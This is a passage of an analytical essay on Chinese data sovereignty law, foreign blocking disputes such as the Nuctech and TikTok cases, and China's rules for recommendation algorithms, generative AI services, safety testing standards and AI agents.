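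The flexible enforcement Hong favors spares companies a penalty at home, but makes it harder for them to persuade a foreign court that they face one. American judges take a blocking rule seriously when the state behind it punishes violators, and the violators China would have to punish are often the companies Hong wants to help. Wang is right about how courts behave, but Hong is right that companies are the ones harmed by strict enforcement. Wang concedes that enforcement alone could trap them between two legal systems.

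They also disagree about whether the data-controller standard is lawful. Wang argues that a state may make laws about conduct abroad but may not enforce them on another state's territory without consent, and that compelling a company to retrieve data stored there amounts to enforcement. The Belgian court's answer is that the handover takes place in the state demanding the data. This is a stronger argument than Wang allows, because no foreign official enters the country where the data are stored, but it does little to help a state that has lost control over what leaves its servers.

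Liu Tianjiao defends territorial sovereignty on grounds of fairness, arguing that the ideal of free data flows favours countries that already dominate the internet and has become a cover for extending their jurisdiction. The article calls for blocking legislation that lists objectionable foreign laws and lets victims claim damages. It also warns against rigidity and urges "necessary restraint" (必要谦抑) in the use of data sovereignty, a phrase from the title of an earlier chapter by Hong, which the article cites. Jun Xin (2024), in *数据主权规则博弈的中国进路*, likewise wants China to keep the traditional idea of sovereignty while moving from passive defence towards efficiency and cooperation, and few of these writers defend a purely territorial policy.

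### The forecast and what followed

Hong was right that powers to obtain data stored abroad would keep expanding. Under the EU's electronic evidence rules, adopted in 2023 and applied since August 2026, providers that serve the EU must produce data wherever they store it. If a foreign law forbids disclosure, a court may weigh that law and the other country's security interests, but Wang notes that the final text dropped a duty to consult that country's authorities.

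The bloc that Hong feared has been slow to form. Seven years after the CLOUD Act, Wang counted only Britain and Australia as qualifying governments. China has also taken part in international rule-making. The UN General Assembly adopted a cybercrime convention in December 2024, after China and Russia had pushed for negotiations. Wang reads Article 27 as letting a state order providers on its territory to produce subscriber information they control, even if it is stored elsewhere, while other data still go through mutual legal assistance. This supports Hong's advice to negotiate, but it also makes it harder for China to reject the data-controller standard in principle.

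China has made some of the procedural changes Hong asked for. Rules from 2024 created a review mechanism, with an office under the Ministry of Justice, that lets people and companies in China seek clearance to give criminal evidence to foreign authorities.

But China has also strengthened its defences, as Hong predicted it would have to if it relied on them. On 7 April 2026 the State Council issued a regulation on countering improper foreign jurisdiction, which the Ministry of Justice then used to protect Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The European Commission was investigating whether Nuctech had received unfair foreign subsidies and wanted the emails of staff at its European subsidiaries, which were stored on the parent company's servers in China. On 15 May the ministry declared the demand improper and forbade any organisation or person to comply with it or help others comply.

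In *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, Mei (2026) explains the consequences for Nuctech's subsidiaries. If they comply with the Commission, China can fine them or restrict their business, and Chinese citizens or organisations that suffer losses from this can sue them in a Chinese court. If they refuse, the Commission can fine them and may draw conclusions against them about the subsidies. To comply lawfully in China, they would have to ask the ministry for an exemption. Mei considers Chinese enforcement against European companies with no assets in China largely symbolic. That is less true of Nuctech, whose parent is in China and controls the server.

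China can now point to this case as the kind of public action that Wang found missing in American courtrooms, though a prohibition is weaker evidence than a penalty. The case is also close to the outcome Hong wants to avoid, because a Chinese company with a business in Europe now faces incompatible orders from two governments.

### TikTok and American limits on data flows

Hong's 2021 article mentions TikTok only as an example of a product split into separate versions, and it predates both the 2024 law against the app and the American limits on sending data to China. Its ideas still fit the dispute well. Splitting Douyin from TikTok separated the users and their data, but American critics were worried about who controlled the company.

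The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, argues in *TikTok* (2024) that the app can influence public opinion on a huge scale and that its parent, ByteDance, has no practical means of resisting pressure from the Chinese Communist Party. It concludes that only separating TikTok from the party's reach would protect national security. Sifaoui's *The USA national security framing of platform governance* (2026) similarly describes the central concern as foreign legal leverage, which ordinary regulation may not be able to contain, over a platform with great reach and a great deal of data.

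The concern about TikTok's data comes from applying the data-controller standard to China. If Washington can obtain data stored in Ireland through Microsoft, Beijing can presumably obtain data stored in Texas through ByteDance. Hong's wider definition of sovereignty makes this argument easier to make, because once a state counts its companies' control of data worldwide as part of its own sovereignty, other governments have more reason to treat those companies as its instruments. The 2021 article does not discuss this drawback. The fear of propaganda is a separate concern that no rule on data access would resolve.

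Congress required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, as Axios' *Cyber influencers will miss TikTok, too* (2025) reported. ByteDance did not sell in time. According to *Efforts to ban TikTok in the United States*, a ban was formally in effect from 19 January 2025 to 22 January 2026, but the government never enforced it. The ban ended when a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the American app.

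In *The National Security Internet*, Chander (2026) criticises this kind of remedy as "data localization squared", a demand that local companies hold the data on local servers. China's cloud partnerships follow much the same logic. Chander objects that such controls apply the rules of war to speech and commerce, and cites a Chinese programme to remove American technology as one example.

The United States has also restricted data flows more generally. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14117*, issued on 28 February 2024, aims to keep "countries of concern" from obtaining Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk and government-related data. The main targets are data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal details such as browsing histories and locations. Brown and two other American analysts explain the fear that hostile actors could use such data to target soldiers and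 politicians in *对美国限制向“受关注国家”传输数据的行政令的解读*, a Chinese translation issued by a Peking University institute. The order thus addresses much the same danger as China's category of important data.

The Justice Department's rule under the order took effect on 8 April 2025. It prohibits or restricts transfers to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, according to Conventus Law. It also covers deals with certain companies and people linked to those countries.

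China's foreign ministry called the order discriminatory and said it stretched the idea of national security too far. The charge of discrimination has some basis, since the American rule names countries, unlike China's export rules. But the CAC examines the laws of the recipient's country when it assesses a transfer, so China can reach a similar result case by case. In *美国数据跨境监管立场转向*, Zhou Hui and Yan Wenguang (2025) argue that the United States turned from free to "secure" data flows because of exaggerated security fears, protectionism and a challenge to its dominance in technology. They want China to use the World Trade Organization's dispute system, build its own network of data agreements and help its companies defend their rights abroad.

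Two Americans responded to the order on the day it appeared: Peter Swire, whose research supplied Hong's ten-month figure, and Samm Sacks, Hong's opponent in the debate over the Specification. Swire and Sacks (2024), in *Limiting Data Broker Sales in the Name of U.S. National Security*, called the order's security goals admirable but thought it might well be ineffective and could even be counterproductive. Three weeks later, China relaxed its own data export rules. Geopolitechs' *Recent U.S. 'data decoupling' rules stirs public debate in China* described the two countries as apparently heading in opposite directions.

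## Regulating algorithms and generative AI

The disputes over Didi and TikTok are mostly about who can access data. In the Hong Kong lecture of May 2023, Hong also considers what a system can do to people once it has their data. He explains this in three stages in the lecture slides, starting with an ordinary phone app.

The user gives the app some information, and a server stores it, does some simple computing and returns an answer. The interest that needs protecting at this stage is the user's expectation of privacy. Hong pairs this stage with the classic principles of data protection, including a clear purpose, consent and collecting no more data than necessary.

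The next stage adds sensors around the user, which collect information whether or not anyone opens an app. The new problem is data fusion, which can make harmless records revealing, as with the ride-hailing trip log.

In the last stage the devices also make decisions. Phones and sensors process data locally, an "AI brain" updates their software, and the system "acts back on the individual" (系统反作用于个人). Hong therefore argues that users should have fair treatment and protection from manipulation as well as privacy.

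Consent does not secure either aim. Suppose two people let a video app use their viewing history to choose what they see. The app shows one of them adverts for well-paid jobs and the other adverts for loans. Neither can detect this from their own screen, and a longer consent form would not help, because the difference appears only when someone compares many users. CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a translated Chinese commentary from 2022, gives the real example of LinkedIn's search algorithm, which placed male job seekers higher.

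Manipulation weakens consent. If the feed's software detects that a user stays up watching quarrels, it will show that user more of them. The user keeps choosing to watch, but the app has helped shape that choice, so continued use is poor evidence of agreement. This can happen even if the company collected all the data lawfully and leaked none of it.

Chinese law had already begun to go beyond consent. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and bans unreasonable differences in price. Hong's slides list a planned standard to support that article but do not define fairness or manipulation. It is much harder for regulators to decide what is fair, or when persuasion becomes manipulation, than to check whether an app asked for permission.

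### The recommendation rules and algorithm filing

The CAC and three other agencies issued rules on recommendation algorithms on 31 December 2021, and they took effect in March 2022. In these rules, "recommendation" includes search filters, rankings, the dispatching of work and generated content as well as feeds, according to the translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*.

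Providers must tell users that they are using an algorithm and explain its basic principles. Users can switch off recommendations, ask for ones that don't use their personal characteristics, and delete the tags a company has attached to them. Providers may not design algorithms that lead people into addiction or overspending, or use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Delivery platforms and similar services must protect workers' pay and rest.

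This covers a good part of Hong's last two aims, but the protection against unfairness is incomplete. The drafters removed a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" from the final version, as Toner and colleagues note. The rules against manipulation stop companies from steering users in some ways, but the state also requires platforms to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and display suitable content on front pages and in lists of popular searches.

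The duty to file an algorithm applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that they can spread opinions or bring people together to act. A provider has ten working days from launch to submit:

- its name, the form of the service and the field in which it uses the algorithm;
- the type of algorithm;
- a self-assessment report;
- the information it intends to publish.

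If the documents are complete, the authorities must register the filing within 30 working days and issue a number, which the provider displays on its site or app.

A filing shows the regulator who runs an algorithm and what the company says it does. This is useful because officials then know whom to inspect and can hold the company to its description. But they check the filing for completeness, and the company does its own risk assessment. "Ranks videos by predicted interest" would accurately describe the video app above whether or not its feed exploits users' bad habits. To find out whether it does, officials would have to use their separate power to assess the algorithm. The company must keep records and give technical help for such assessments.

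Even then the answer may be unclear. The commentary that CSIS translated explains that a simple statistical model shows how much weight each input carries, while engineers often cannot explain a result from a deep neural network. The effects of a recommendation system also emerge over long periods and across many users, so it is hard to verify that a company carried out its audit. The commentary's author, an IT professional, needed some time to find the off switch in several major apps even when looking for it, and suggested that companies should have to ask before personalising anything.

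The penalties are small for a large platform. Fines under the rules range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and apply only in serious cases or when a platform refuses to correct the problem.

From November 2024 to February 2025 the four agencies ran a campaign against repetitive feeds, rigged popularity lists, price discrimination and algorithms that harm delivery workers. The lawyer Cai Ming describes the campaign in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*. The CAC said afterwards that it had achieved some results but problems persisted, according to MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025). Three years of filing had evidently not solved these problems. Hong's slides place the recommendation rules in a history of content regulation but do not cover how well filing works.

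### Generative AI in a line of content rules

That history begins with the 2011 version of the general measures on internet services and with rules for online news. Rules from 2018 introduced security assessments for services that can sway public opinion, and a 2019 regulation dealt with the "ecology" of online content. The deep-synthesis rules followed the recommendation rules. They have been in force since January 2023 and cover technology that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. Hong places generative AI last in this sequence, under the heading of AI "from the perspective of content security" (内容安全视角下的AI).

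The deep-synthesis rules divide duties among service providers, the companies that supply their technology, and users. Providers must label generated content, conspicuously if it could mislead the public, and nobody may tamper with the labels. Yang Dong, Li Mingxuan and colleagues (2026), in a Renmin University report titled *生成式人工智能对网络信息内容治理的挑战及其应对*, describe how further measures in March 2025 distinguished visible labels from hidden ones and also gave duties to the platforms that spread the content. The labels matter because people are bad at spotting generated material. In one experiment the report cites, participants told generated images from real ones only about 62% of the time.

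Hong spoke while the CAC was working on its next set of rules. The CAC had published draft measures for generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May (Sun and Zeng, 2023, *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*). It approved the final text on 23 May, according to the official order, and published it with six other bodies in July as the Interim Measures, which have been in force since 15 August 2023.

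The final Interim Measures are much milder than the draft. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes them as turning sharply from the draft's concern with control to give more weight to innovation. The draft covered development as well as use. The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in China, so a laboratory can train a model, or a company can use one internally, without complying with them. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, thought this greatly reduced the burden on developers. The final text also dropped the draft's own fines and regulators' power to end a service, as PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) points out, though regulators can still suspend one.

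Hong's slide on generative AI names harmful content, black-box models and training data as the problems to solve.

**Harmful content.** Hong asks whether control should come before or after release. A platform can delete a post when someone complains, but a chatbot produces a new answer for every user, and often nobody can review it before that user reads it. The April draft imposed strict duties at both points. Generated content had to be true and accurate, and a provider that discovered a prohibited answer had three months to retrain the model not to repeat it.

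The final text requires providers to take effective measures to make answers more accurate and reliable, which is more realistic, since no developer could guarantee that a language model's output was true. It also drops the three-month deadline, but a provider must still stop prohibited output, correct the model and report the matter.

The list of prohibited content in Article 4 of the Interim Measures remains wide, running from inciting subversion, terrorism and ethnic hatred to pornography and harming the country's image. A public chatbot therefore needs filters on both questions and answers, a complaints channel, and staff who can act on user reports. Because "harming the national image" is so vague, a company has very little guidance on where to set those filters and good reason to block too much.

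**Black-box models.** Hong's slide has a question mark after "testing methods". The draft required every provider to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering a service to the public. The final text limits both duties to services that can influence opinion or mobilise people, which probably exempts few general-purpose chatbots. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023) calls the two procedures the core regulatory requirements. It also reports that a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in July 2023, telling developers they lacked the required licences.

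TC260 supplied a testing method in February 2024, in *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求*, its basic security requirements for generative AI services. The company doesn't have to explain the inside of the model, only to test what comes out:

1. It writes at least 2,000 questions that cover 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to commercial secrets.
2. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
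3. From a separate set of questions that the chatbot should refuse, it must refuse at least 95%.
4. From another set that it should answer, it may refuse no more than 5%.

The last limit is a good idea, because without it a company could pass by making the chatbot refuse almost everything. The method is weaker as evidence of safety, because the company writes the questions itself, and single questions show little about long conversations or users who try to get round the filters. It answers Hong's question for content, but it would not detect a model that treats groups of users differently or slowly influences what they want.

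Hong's concern is the quality of training data. The draft made providers guarantee that their data were true, accurate, objective and diverse, which nobody could do for data taken from a large part of the internet. The final text requires them to take effective measures to improve those qualities. Providers must also respect intellectual property, and need consent or another legal ground to use personal information.

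TC260's requirements again set numerical thresholds for this. A company samples a source before collecting from it, and may not use it if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. It later checks at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must pass. In these checks, quality mainly means the absence of banned material, and they do little about models that memorise their training data. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 600,000 texts produced by GPT-2, an early language model, which found that at least 604 contained passages copied word for word from the training data, some with personal details.

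*论生成式人工智能的法律风险与治理路径*, an article in a journal of Hong's university, warns of the opposite danger. It argues that good models need large amounts of good data, so the law should allow wider use of publicly available works and personal information. It also proposes replacing fixed content controls with continuous feedback on a model's output. Continuous feedback would suit a fast-changing technology, but looser data rules would worsen the problem of models memorising personal details.

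### Model makers and service providers

The Interim Measures place most duties on the service provider. For example, a small firm that builds a legal-advice chatbot on another company's model is responsible for the chatbot's output, although it never saw most of the training data. Under TC260's requirements, firms that use another company's base model must choose one that the authorities have already registered. This eases the problem and also gives the model's maker a reason to register it.

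Several scholars want the law to divide the duties explicitly. Liu Xuerong (2024), in *从失范到规范*, distinguishes base models, specialist models and the services built on them, and argues that current rules focus on services and neglect the underlying technology. Qin Ruibiao (2024), in *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径*, similarly finds that the Interim Measures are based on ideas that predate large models, such as holding a single platform responsible.

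The Renmin report describes one possible version of such a division. A company that trains its own model would have a high duty of care over data and training. One that adapts an existing model would be responsible mainly for its own changes, and one that only uses another company's model would have almost no training duties. Companies that deal directly with users would have the main responsibility for supervising them, because a firm that sells access to developers can rarely see what the final users do.

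This fits Hong's list of problems better than the Interim Measures do. The maker of a model can check the training data and test the model, while the service provider can filter answers and handle complaints. Blame is harder to divide when a bad answer has several causes. If a user uploads a protected image and the model has also trained on copies of it, both the user and the provider have contributed. Yang and colleagues recommend looking at each party's part in causing the harm, and quote a Hangzhou court that took a flexible view of fault in a dispute over the character Ultraman. The court considered the state of the technology, the cost of a safer design and the effect on the industry. This flexibility is fair to providers but makes liability hard to predict.

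Other critics object to how the state supervises content. Sheng, Liu and Yao (2026), who work at a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, find in *基于行政执法责任界分的生成式人工智能内容安全监管研究* that the responsibilities of the police, the CAC and the industry ministry are blurred and overlap, and they would begin by drawing clear boundaries between the agencies. *何以破解生成式人工智能监管的科林格里奇困境* (2025) focuses more on the problem of rules falling behind the technology, and calls for room to experiment and make mistakes, along with review and supervision.

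Hong's own lecture contains the strongest reason to doubt a content-led approach. Its three-stage account is about systems that make decisions and act on people, but its discussion of generative AI is about a model's inputs and outputs. That was a reasonable way to describe chatbots in 2023, but it poorly describes AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. An agent can do harm without producing any prohibited content, for example by paying the wrong bill or sending private files to a stranger.

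### Agents, companions and a general AI law

An early dispute over AI agents arose in China in late 2025, when a smartphone appeared with one built into its operating system. Samm Sacks's *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (2026) describes an urgent debate about privacy and security. Hong had already identified operating system design as one source of privacy problems in ordinary apps. An agent built into the operating system makes the problem worse, because it may work across many apps while the usual permissions apply to one app at a time.

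On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents that stress safety and control, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Accelerates AI Agent Governance amid Emerging Security Risks* (2026). Li Shuguang, dean of law at Tianjin University, proposed firmer rules on agents' identity, what users have authorised them to do, the records they keep and how people can control them, at a September event reported in Chen Bin's *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* (2026). These rules would address Hong's third stage more directly than a content filter can.

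In December 2025 the CAC also published draft rules on chatbot services that imitate human personalities and offer emotional interaction. Jia and Long (2026) discuss the draft in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*. Hong's concern about manipulation applies even more to these services than to a video feed, since a lonely user may come to trust the chatbot.

Hong took no position on agents, open models, loss of human control or a general AI law in the 2023 lecture. In March 2024, Beijing Institute of Technology (2024) announced that Hong was the only Chinese expert elected to a working group on AI governance at the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical technology. The group was to help decide the commission's priorities in the field.

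China still has no general AI statute in late 2026. It regulates AI mainly through the recommendation rules, the deep-synthesis rules, the Interim Measures and the labelling measures, together with the data laws and TC260's standards. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI, but the article mostly sets policy aims. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, TC260 updated its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The new version includes the risk that people lose control of AI, which the content rules barely address.

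Legal scholars have been drafting a general AI law for years. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) discussed one proposal soon after the State Council, China's cabinet, said it would work towards such a law. Another group of scholars published a draft in March 2024, which is available in English as CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024). The government has been slower. According to Zhang's *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws* (2026), the State Council said in May 2026 that it was working on "comprehensive legislation". Meanwhile, the Supreme People's Court has issued its own AI guidelines, which China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026) covers.

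Li wants a basic AI law soon. Wayne Wei Wang (2025), a researcher at the University of Hong Kong, instead recommends legislating in phases, with local experiments and sector-specific rules before national standards. The history of the Interim Measures supports Wang's approach to technical detail, since the CAC had to abandon several demands within three months of proposing them. But a statute could settle questions that more experiments will not, such as which agency is in charge and how to divide liability between the maker of a model and the firm that uses it. It could also set fines high enough to matter to a large platform.
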